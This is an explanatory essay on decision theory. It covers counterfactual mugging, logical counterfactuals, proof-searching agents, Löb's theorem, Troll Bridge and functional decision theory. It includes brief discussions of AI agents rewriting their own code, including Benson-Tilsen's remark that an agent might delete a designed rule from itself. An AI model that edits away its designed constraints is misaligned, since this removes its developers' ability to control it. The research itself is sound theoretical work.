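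Another worry is that dishonest people could exploit an agent who pays. Someone might keep tossing a coin until it lands tails and only then ask for money. Barnett answers that this is a different game, in which the policy of paying never brings a reward. UDT would recommend refusing if the agent knew she was playing it.

The agent's prior beliefs matter more when she is unsure which games exist. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If *n* is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *n* is less than about 0.33. An agent who updates on having met Omega would ignore No-mega, but under UDT she has to count No-mega too. Another commenter replied that a predictor with the opposite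 preference is about equally likely, so the two roughly cancel out. That is plausible for invented predictors, but it makes the case for paying depend on probabilities the agent would otherwise have no reason to consider.

### When the coin is a mathematical fact

By September 2009, LessWrong contributors were discussing counterfactual mugging together with uncertainty about mathematics, which can replace Omega's coin. Suppose that Omega looks up a distant digit of π that the agent has never calculated. If the digit is odd, Omega asks her for $100. If it is even, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been odd. Before she knows the digit, she is 50% confident that it is even, so the policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950, as it did with the coin.

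She then learns that the digit is odd. Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, this digit could not have been different. To count the even case, she must give weight to a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different.

The rule of choosing by prior beliefs doesn't settle what she should do, because it doesn't specify how much mathematics those beliefs should include. If her prior includes the digits of π, the probability of an even digit is zero and the policy of paying is worth −$100. If her prior leaves the digit uncertain, paying is the better policy if she gives an even digit a probability above 1/101. Dai's 2009 rule allows both results, since a powerful enough mathematical intuition might work out the digit while predicting how the world programs would run.

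The argument from commitment still applies, since the agent would have wanted to bind herself to paying before she calculated the digit. But it is harder to identify the right earlier time than with a coin, where it is just before she learns the result. She needs some mathematics to evaluate any policy, and she could have learned the rest in many different orders. The answer is therefore less clear than with a coin, even for someone willing to pay in the original game. Ignoring mathematical knowledge also has practical disadvantages, which became a central problem in later work on agents with limited computing power.

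### Can a causal theory choose policies?

Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in Dai's theory. The first is to choose policies instead of acts. The second is to suppose that the agent's algorithm gives a different output, so that the output of every instance of the algorithm changes together. Someone who distrusts logical counterfactuals might hope to keep the first idea and evaluate policies by what they cause.

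Soares and Fallenstein argue that this would not be enough, using a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has stolen a wealthy AI agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if studying the code makes them confident that the agent would pay. After the theft but before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

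Let *a* be the probability of an attack. The researcher is studying a copy of the old code, and nothing the agent does now can influence that copy, so a causal agent treats *a* as fixed. It then expects to lose 150*a* million dollars if it rewrites itself and only 100*a* million if it doesn't. Even a causal agent that chooses policies would therefore leave itself unchanged, and the researcher would foresee this and attack. UDT recommends rewriting, because the stolen code would also lead to the decision to rewrite, so the researcher would expect no payment.

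### Meacham's initial beliefs

According to Barnett, Meacham thought it regrettable for a decision theory to have agents act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. In his cohesive decision theory of 2010, the agent chooses a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. Barnett gives the formula as

EU(π) = Σ Cr(ICr) × [Σ ICr(o : π) × U(o)]

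Here π is the strategy, and ICr is a possible set of initial credences, the degrees of belief the agent ought to have before she has any evidence. She may be unsure what these should be, so the outer sum weights each possibility by her present confidence in it, written Cr(ICr). The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*.

The colon deliberately leaves open how outcomes depend on the strategy. If it stands for evidential dependence, supposing a different strategy changes what the agent expects both a predictor and an exact copy to do. If it stands for causal dependence, a predictor or a copy depends on the strategy only if the strategy is among its causes. The formula doesn't specify which physical thing the strategy is or when it came into existence, so it doesn't settle whether the strategy is a cause of either one.

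Following Greene, Barnett objects that in Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, the agent needs to consider her choice from an earlier time, whereas Meacham has her consider it with less evidence. This objection is persuasive on the causal reading. The agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't seen the forecast, so she has no knowledge of it to set aside, and giving up her other evidence would not make her choice a cause of the forecast.

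### Spohn's causal argument for taking one box

In 2012, Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take only one box. According to Barnett, Spohn uses two causal diagrams. In the full diagram, arrows run from the agent's decision, which includes her intention to act, to her act and to the prediction, so the decision is a common cause of both. Spohn then simplifies the diagram by deleting the decision node and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. In the simplified diagram, when the agent supposes that she takes one box, the prediction changes too, so one-boxing is better.

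Spohn treats the new arrow as shorthand for the common cause he removed from the diagram, and he denies that it represents causation backwards in time. The agent changes the node for her act, which stands in for the decision behind it, and the predictor is downstream of that node. An exact copy of the agent is also downstream if the same decision causes the copy's choice. If the copy decides through its own separate process, the diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision to the copy, and Spohn's method gives her no causal reason to cooperate.

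Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with independently discovering the idea of changing the output of a decision algorithm. Barnett reads him as a purely causal theorist and suspects their two theories are equivalent. Barnett's reading fits the diagrams better, since they contain only causes, but the order of events then matters. If the predictor made the forecast on Friday and the agent first considers the boxes on Monday, her intention on Monday can't have caused the forecast, so the decision node must stand for something that already existed on Friday.

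### Where is the policy?

Barnett's own theory, policy-based causal decision theory, tries to say what that earlier thing is. Its formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(O | do(policy = A)) × U(O)

where "policy = A" means that the agent is the kind of agent who does A in the present problem. The policy node has one arrow to the act and may have others to predictions or copies. Barnett places it at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this could be the original source code, even if it was only pseudocode on a napkin. For a human, it would be some collection of neurons.

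In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent, which puts it downstream of the policy node, so Barnett's theory recommends taking one box. In retro blackmail, the stolen copy comes from the original source code. If the policy were different, that code and everything copied from it would change too, so the agent should rewrite itself. Barnett wants the same answer here as Soares and Fallenstein, but they disagree about whether a causal agent can reach it, because they put the policy at different times.

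Whether exact copies of an agent are downstream of the policy node depends on how they came to exist. Barnett imagines two graduate students who never make mistakes. In one story, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and each student builds an agent that runs it. The policy node is the writing on the whiteboard, so both agents are downstream of it, and each should cooperate with the other. In a second story, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students, working separately, happen to produce the same algorithm. The policy node is now one student's design, which doesn't affect the other's, so Barnett's theory recommends defecting.

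The agents could be exactly alike in both stories, so they might not know which history was real. Let *s* be an agent's probability that they share an origin of the first kind. In the twin dilemma, the shift Δ is then *s*, and she should cooperate if *s* is greater than 0.001. A policy-based causal agent would therefore cooperate unless she was almost certain that the match was a coincidence. In practice she would seldom choose differently from a UDT agent, although the two theories give different reasons and disagree about coincidental copies.

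It is harder to say whether Barnett's theory is causal. Once the policy node has changed, the calculation uses only causal relations. But an agent who deliberates on Monday doesn't cause her design to have been different the previous Friday. Barnett says that choosing to take one box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent who takes one box. Joyce would deny this, since he thinks an agent facing the boxes can only wish she had been that kind of agent. Barnett has moved the supposition back to a time before the prediction. This is a reasonable proposal about what to hold fixed, but causal dependence alone can't justify it.

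Barnett also has to explain why the supposition should not go back further. In a deterministic universe, the first moment of history already settles what the agent will do. He replies that the agent controls only things that implement her decision procedure, which excludes both the early universe and the researcher who wrote her code. But he concedes that the boundary is less clear for human brains. If a lesion counts as part of a smoker's policy, his theory implies that she should give up smoking, and he admits that where to draw the line "appears worryingly arbitrary".

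### Policies and forgotten choices

The content of a policy matters as much as its location. Barnett describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If the probability that she preregistered is *r*, joining is worth

*r* × $50 + (1 − *r*) × (−$50) = $100*r* − $50

so she should join only if *r* is at least 0.5. The best plan last year would have been to preregister and then join. If she now simply carries out her part of that plan, she will join even when she has almost certainly missed the discount.

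Barnett avoids this by distinguishing policies only by what they imply for the present choice. Her two policies are to join and not to join, and her uncertainty about last year is the same under both. His theory then agrees with CDT. The example shows that "act as you would have committed yourself to act" is too simple a rule for someone who may not have followed the rest of the plan.

Choosing policies isn't enough to justify paying Omega either. Barnett points out that an agent could change her policy node and still hold the coin's result fixed at tails, in which case she should refuse. He therefore adds a rule, so that his theory recommends paying, that she should not condition on anything she observed after her policy originated and before she acted.

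### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents these choices in one kind of diagram. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the resulting utility. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism that determines how each of these behaves. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, which has arrows to the decision and to the mechanism behind the prediction.

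The graph makes the difference between CDT and its updateless version explicit:

CDT: E[U | do(decision), observations]

Updateless CDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

Updateless causal decision theory makes two changes to causal decision theory. It sets the agent's decision rule instead of her decision, and it no longer conditions on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues stress that she needs both changes to act as she would have committed herself to act.

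They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since she can already see what they contain. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents who follow this advice average $11,000. An agent who takes one box when it is full, and both when it is empty, averages

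0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If the predictor had to forecast an agent's actual choice, the agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second box was empty and both when it was full. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this contradiction by making accurate predictions depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on the decision.

For the twin prisoner's dilemma, they describe an agent and her exact copy, whose decision rules come from the same source code. A physical intervention on the agent's rule changes what her own copy of the code compiles into, but not her twin's. Because the source code is a common cause of both rules, her twin's rule is not downstream of the node that updateless CDT changes. A logical intervention instead supposes that the code compiles differently everywhere, which puts the twin's rule downstream of hers.

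| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless, with logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Barnett would often recommend cooperating with a twin where MacDermott and colleagues' updateless CDT recommends defecting, although both use only physical causes. If the twins' source code has a single origin, Barnett supposes a change to that origin, which changes both twins, whereas MacDermott and colleagues suppose a change to one agent's rule after the two copies have separated. Choosing a policy is therefore enough to affect a predictor who examines that policy, but it affects a twin only if the supposition also changes something the twins share.

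The last row of the table is MacDermott and colleagues' interpretation of functional decision theory. It has a practical disadvantage compared with updateless CDT. Researchers could in principle learn the effects of a decision rule by randomly assigning rules to similar agents and recording what happens. They can't run a comparable experiment for a logical intervention, because they can't make the same code compile differently everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent would need something like a formal theory of logical causality to find out what such an intervention would change.

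## Attempts to define logical dependence by proof, 2010 to 2020

From 2010, contributors to LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to build a theory of logical causality out of formal proofs, long before MacDermott and colleagues called for such a theory. They wanted to replace Dai's "mathematical intuition" with something exact. They hoped to say that the twin's choice depends on the agent's if the agent can prove that the two will match.

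If a deterministic program defects, supposing that it cooperates contradicts mathematics, much like supposing that 7 is even. In classical logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any if-then statement with a false first part is true. For a program that defects, "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000" and "if I cooperate, I get nothing" are therefore both true.

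An agent that relies on true conditionals can therefore do very badly. Suppose an agent would get 1,000 from the first of two acts and 5 from the second. An adviser says that if the agent does the first act, it will get 1, and if it does the second, it will get 5. The agent believes this and does the second act. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent never did the first act and the second because the agent got 5.

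### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that uses provable conditionals instead of true ones. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, the agent is a program inside a larger program, the world, which runs the agent and calculates a utility. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if I output *a*, the utility is *u*". It then chooses the act for which it has proved the highest utility.

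In most control problems, someone specifies how the outcome depends on a variable, such as the setting of a thermostat. Here, as Vladimir Nesov noted in *Controlling Constant Programs*, neither the agent program nor the world program has a variable to set, and the output of each is already fixed. The agent has to discover by reasoning how the world's output is connected to its own.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the world runs the agent's code once in each room and looks up the payoff. The agent can reason as follows:

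1. Both rooms run the same program on the same input, so the outputs are equal.
2. If I output "cooperate", my twin does too, and I get $1,000,000.
3. If I output "defect", my twin does too, and I get $1,000.

It therefore cooperates, although nothing passes between the rooms and no step of the proof involves a cause. The proof makes the shift, Δ, equal to 1. The twin's code can look different from the agent's, as long as the agent can prove that the two programs always give the same output. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because it finds them as part of the proof.

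Slepnev also explained why the false premises seem to do no harm. If the agent could prove that it won't cooperate, it could then prove that cooperating would bring any sum at all, however large, so it would cooperate. But sound axioms prove only truths, so they can't prove that an agent won't do what it does. If the axioms are sound and the search is long enough, the agent will never find such a proof.

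This protection applies only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would bring the best result. Using the proof search to find the program's best output may give the answer "Medium". Because the program provably never outputs "Medium", one can prove that outputting "Medium" would bring the best result.

Being able to prove what someone else will do can also be a handicap. In a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a person and a proof-searching agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent predicts people perfectly, so they write 9. The agent proves that the person will write 9, and its best choice is then 1.

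### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post by Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that valid proofs could mislead such an agent. The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the agent this program:

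- Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*".
- If there is such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take $5.
- Otherwise, take $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5. This is surprising because the world pays the agent whichever amount it takes, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take $10.

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Slepnev's agents typically use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs run. It might seem that such a system could safely prove, for any statement P, that if P has a proof then P is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only when it can also prove P. In symbols, where □P means that P has a proof:

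□(□P → P) → □P

To show that P has a proof, it is therefore enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true. A proof can have this effect when programs act on what they prove. Suppose each of two programs will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so what it proves would be true. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate if they search long enough, even if their code is different.

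The agent choosing between the two bills is in a similar position, but here the theorem leads it to the worse choice. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes $5.
3. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true because its first part is false.
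5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

| Statement | True of an agent that takes $5? |
|---|---|
| If I take $5, I get $5 | Yes |
| If I take $5, I get $0 | No |
| If I take $10, I get $10 | Yes |
| If I take $10, I get $0 | Yes |

The agent has made no logical error. It relied on the last statement in the table, which is true only because the agent relied on it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent never takes $10 and so never sees its prediction fail.

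A person can harmlessly have an equally absurd thought. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." Her strange prediction is about the worse option, so she still takes the better one, whereas the agent's is about the better option and leads it to take the worse one.

Spurious proofs might also mislead an agent that, unlike this one, could be led by a proof to take $10. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each act would bring, starting with the shortest. In this simple world it takes $10, because the correct proof is very short. But a programmer could rewrite the world so that it pays the same sums by a more complicated calculation. The correct proof would then be longer, while the spurious one would hardly change in length, so the agent might find the spurious proof first.

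Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies which searches lead an agent to the wrong choice. The agent has a list of possible utilities for each act, works through it in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove. If it first checks whether taking $5 brings $5 and whether taking $10 brings $0, it takes $5. If it first checks whether taking $10 brings $10, it takes $10. The spurious argument that taking $10 brings $0 works only if the agent knows its own search order, because the agent must prove that it would reach the $0 result before the $10 one.

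### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's repair makes the agent do any act that it proves it won't do. In December 2011, Slepnev built this rule into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent has three steps:

1. If there is a proof that I won't do some act, do that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, find a provable utility for each act.
3. Do the act with the highest utility.

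LessWrong contributors call the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent could prove that it won't take $10, it would take $10, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound axioms allow no such proof. They also allow no proof that taking $10 brings $0, because the agent can already prove from the world's code that taking $10 brings $10, and the two results together would imply that it doesn't take $10. The only result it can prove for taking $10 is therefore $10, so it takes the $10. The agent never has to carry out the first step, but having that step in its program makes the other two reliable.

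Benson-Tilsen proves that a search order guarantees this simple class of agents the best result only if it checks the highest possible utility first for every act. This is equivalent to the method above, because an agent that could prove it won't do an act could also prove that the act brings the highest utility, and so would do it.

The repair has drawbacks. Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a statement has a proof, which no computer can do. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

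The rule can also prevent cooperation between near-twins. Suppose one agent first checks for a proof that it won't cooperate, and the other for a proof that it won't defect. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the first agent would cooperate and the second would defect. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out, and the first agent can't prove that the second would match its cooperation. This happens even though the difference between the agents would never matter if arithmetic is consistent.

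Real agents are never quite certain what they will do, and some people have suggested that this solves the problem. Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty only gives the agent some prediction about each act, and that prediction may not be sensible. An agent might be confident that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because it would only turn right if it were malfunctioning, and so it always turns left.

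Another suggestion is to make the agent occasionally try each act at random to learn its effects. This works if an act has the same effects when done at random as when done regularly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny random chance of theft but would never hire a guard who steals regularly. An agent that learned about stealing only from its random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable.

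### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found an example in which the problem returns even for an agent that plays chicken. Demski presents it as a story about a troll guarding a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses because its logic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. As far as anyone knows, Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an agent that reasons with it would be safe if it crossed.

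The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that crosses only if it can prove that crossing brings 10:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. It must have proved that crossing brings 10.
2. Since it does cross, it can also prove that it crosses, by checking its own program.
3. It can therefore prove that the bridge survives, and so that its axioms are consistent.
4. By a famous theorem of Kurt Gödel's, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent.
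5. The axioms are therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

The agent can carry out this whole argument, so it proves that crossing brings −10, and it does not cross. An agent with the chicken rule reaches the same conclusion by a slightly longer argument that uses Löb's theorem.

It isn't surprising that an agent that acts only on proofs refuses to cross, because it can't prove that crossing is safe. But its certainty that crossing would be a disaster is odd, since crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat's more abstract version, *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, argues that we should trust this intuition and deny that the bad result is a real consequence of the act.

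One might expect an agent that uses probabilities to do better. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents would keep their own properties over time. They turn to agents that maximise expected utility partly because Löb's theorem obstructs agents that need proofs. In Troll Bridge, an agent that gave the explosion a 1% chance would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

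But suppose the agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute, and has a chicken rule that makes it take any action it gives probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. The agent becomes certain, by another argument from Löb's theorem, that crossing would set off the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, because it never weighs the risk.

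Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion in that the agent avoids an act, crossing, because it is a sign of a hidden defect. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to infer that its logic was broken. But the agent is deciding whether to cross, and crossing has no effect on whether its logic is broken. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who can force checkmate by moving her queen into danger. The player rejects the move because she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

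The troll example is artificial, but it is a persuasive test of the definition. The agent assumes that it does an act and looks at what follows, which is how an evidentialist treats a piece of news. Requiring a proof of each consequence makes the inference certain, but it doesn't make the consequence an effect of the act.

### Forgetting one's own program

Some researchers concluded that the agent shouldn't suppose a contradiction in the first place. Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that it should instead forget enough about itself for several consistent possibilities to remain. In the five-and-ten problem, it could forget everything except that it takes $5 with some probability *p* and $10 otherwise. It then expects

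5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

dollars, which is highest when *p* is 0. On Leong's account, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten. The proposal works well here because it is obvious what to forget. Leong offers no general rule for this, and in the twin dilemma the answer depends on it. An agent that forgets its own program but remembers its twin's will defect.

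### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) begins with a robot that learns that its source code is a program called A. The robot does X, and later runs A and finds that A outputs X. It still feels that it could have done Y. But in a world where the robot had the same code and did Y, A would have to output Y, and A actually outputs X. Taylor doubts that anyone will ever have a good theory of such worlds, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction.

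One of Taylor's alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what would follow from each act. Its options are possibilities only in the sense that it hasn't yet ruled them out. This is close to how the proof-searching agent works, and Taylor concedes that it is also vulnerable to spurious proofs.

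It also makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's choice. A faster computer that has already worked out that the robot does X will find that every conditional beginning "if the robot does Y" is trivially true. It then can't judge whether the robot chose well, at least in the terms the robot used.

Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had done Y after learning about its code, its code would have been some other program, B, instead of A, and the robot would have seen B when it looked. What the robot sees therefore depends on its whole policy, including what it does later. This hypothetical world contains no contradiction. The view also blocks the spurious argument, because a proof that program A takes $5 implies nothing about what would happen if the agent took $10 and so had different code.

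But if the code had been different, the programmers would have had to write something else, so supposing different code also means supposing a different past. The answer to the twin dilemma may then depend on whether the two programs have a common origin, as in Barnett's policy-based theory.

There are also many programs that would have done Y, and the theory doesn't say which one to imagine. A commenter on Taylor's post described a robot that has learned from long experience that going left gives a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such a robot might be very different from the real one, and going right might give a reward of 100 there. The robot would then go right, even though the real world doesn't offer that reward.

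Taylor replied that imagining a program built to maximise utility picking the worse option is even stranger. But Taylor agreed that the problem resembles the smoking lesion and that the theory would have a lot in common with EDT. The commenter's objection seems stronger than the reply, because a consistent world doesn't help an agent if it is the wrong world to compare with its own. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code worked less well than the 2020 post suggested.

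### What the proofs leave out

In the twin dilemma, the agent can prove that if it cooperates, its twin cooperates. In Troll Bridge, it can prove that if it crosses, arithmetic is inconsistent. The two results have the same logical form, and a causal theorist would ignore both. Anyone who cooperates because of logical dependence wants to act on the first and ignore the second. That requires holding the consistency of arithmetic fixed while letting the twin's output change, but neither proof shows which fact to hold fixed. Proving that an act implies an outcome is therefore not enough to show that the act makes a difference to it.

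Benson-Tilsen mentions that spurious results can be avoided by putting other programs in the agent's place and seeing what each would earn. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that takes $10 earns $10, and no contradiction arises. But someone must first decide which parts of the world count as the agent's place. Demski and Garrabrant remark that this decision is most of the difficulty. In the twin dilemma it is all of it, because what a program earns depends on whether it is put in one room or both.

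## Functional decision theory and its critics, from 2017

The proof-searching agents had to work out how the world depended on their output. Yudkowsky and Soares set that problem aside in their 2017 paper. Their functional decision theory (FDT) takes the pattern of logical dependence as given, much as CDT takes the pattern of causes as given, and specifies how an agent should use it to choose. She should regard her decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs, goals and observations into an act, and ask which output would have the best results. CDT instead has her ask which physical act would have the best results.

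### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, the displays of two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 both subjunctively depend on the sum. A causal theorist might attribute the match to a common cause, since all calculators on Earth share some history. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the displays would still match if the calculators were on different sides of the universe, one from Earth and the other from aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

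Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match doesn't count as subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

### The formula and its graph

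Both theories can use Pearl's do-operator. The agent chooses the act *a* that maximises one of these quantities:

CDT: E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

V is the utility of the outcome, and E gives its expected value. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and *x* for her observations. In her model, the variable FDT(P, G, *x*) represents her decision function's output for those inputs. She can include the variable without knowing its value.

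In Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows lead to the payoff. Bold type marks the variable that the agent sets.

| Theory | Chain through the agent | Chain through the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | predisposition → **act** → payoff | predisposition → prediction → payoff |
| FDT | **function's output** → act → payoff | **function's output** → prediction → payoff |

When a causal agent sets her act, the prediction doesn't change. A functional agent instead sets the variable on which both the act and the prediction depend, so changing it changes both.

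The formulas also differ in that a causal agent conditions on what she has seen, whereas a functional agent uses it only to pick out which variable to set. She allows that a different output might have led her to see something else. FDT is therefore updateless as well as logical. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes it as a generalisation of UDT.

### Why a predictor depends on the choice and a lesion does not

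In the twin dilemma, both prisoners compute the same function, so the graph has an arrow from the function's output to each prisoner's choice. The shift Δ is therefore 1, and the agent cooperates.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's predictor does not have to run the agent's function line by line, because an accurate model of it is enough to give the agent a kind of twin inside the predictor's mind. FDT therefore gives each option the same expected value as EDT does, and the agent takes one box. This choice is also ratifiable under FDT. An agent who follows this reasoning will be nearly sure that she takes one box, and so nearly sure that the opaque box is full. She still has no reason to switch, because to consider taking both boxes she must suppose that her function returns "two-box", in which case the opaque box is probably empty.

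The lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but it contains no model of anyone's reasoning, and nothing in the process that leads to cancer computes the output of the agent's function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 to those who enjoy it. People without the lesion slightly dislike smoking, so they have different goals and compute a different function, and the agent doesn't know which function is hers.

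Let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. Suppose the function belonging to people who enjoy smoking returns "smoke". This controls her act only if she has the lesion, and it leaves her chance of cancer alone, so:

Value of "smoke" − value of "refrain" = *p* × $1,000

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who follows FDT smokes, as she would under CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the case, because it requires people not to know their own desires, and because if everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation between smoking and cancer would disappear.

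They prefer XOR blackmail, a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

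An evidentialist takes paying as proof that the house is sound, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. The tickle defence can't help her, since she may know her own mind perfectly. But if *t* is the probability of termites, people who pay lose $1,000,000*t* + $1,000(1 − *t*) on average, while people who refuse lose an average of $1,000,000*t*. Paying affects the circumstances in which the letter arrives, not whether the house has termites. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

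### A case against causal decision theory

Soares and Levinstein also use an old story to argue that CDT ignores something it shouldn't. In their version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted perfectly where she will be and written down which city he will visit. She values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost her $1.

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Under CDT, Death's location doesn't vary with her choice, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as she becomes confident that she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo and staying looks better, so neither choice is ratifiable. In James Joyce's solution, she reconsiders until she is 50.05% confident of staying, when the two options have equal value. A functional agent supposes that the city in Death's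 appointment book changes with her output. She expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the $1 cost of fleeing.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent values her life at $1,000,000 and can buy, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Deciding by the coin would give her a 50% chance of survival, whereas without it she is certain to die. At Joyce's equilibrium, however, a causal agent evaluates her options as though Death's location were independent of her choice, so she calculates that she would do equally well without the coin and declines to buy it.

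This is harder for a causal theorist to accept than leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000. The agent refuses the coin to save a dollar, although she knows that she will die if she refuses it. But an evidentialist would also buy the coin, so the case gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

### Fair problems

Any theory does badly if someone punishes its followers. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique from June 2026, describes a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and her payoff depends on what she does or would do in that problem, not on how she decides. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. They haven't found a problem that seems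 fair to them in which FDT does worse than a rival.

The boundary between fair and unfair problems is hard to draw. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Payoffs then depend only on acts, but the FDT agent is always punished, while followers of other theories may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this problem unfair but admit that they can't yet define fairness in a way that excludes it.

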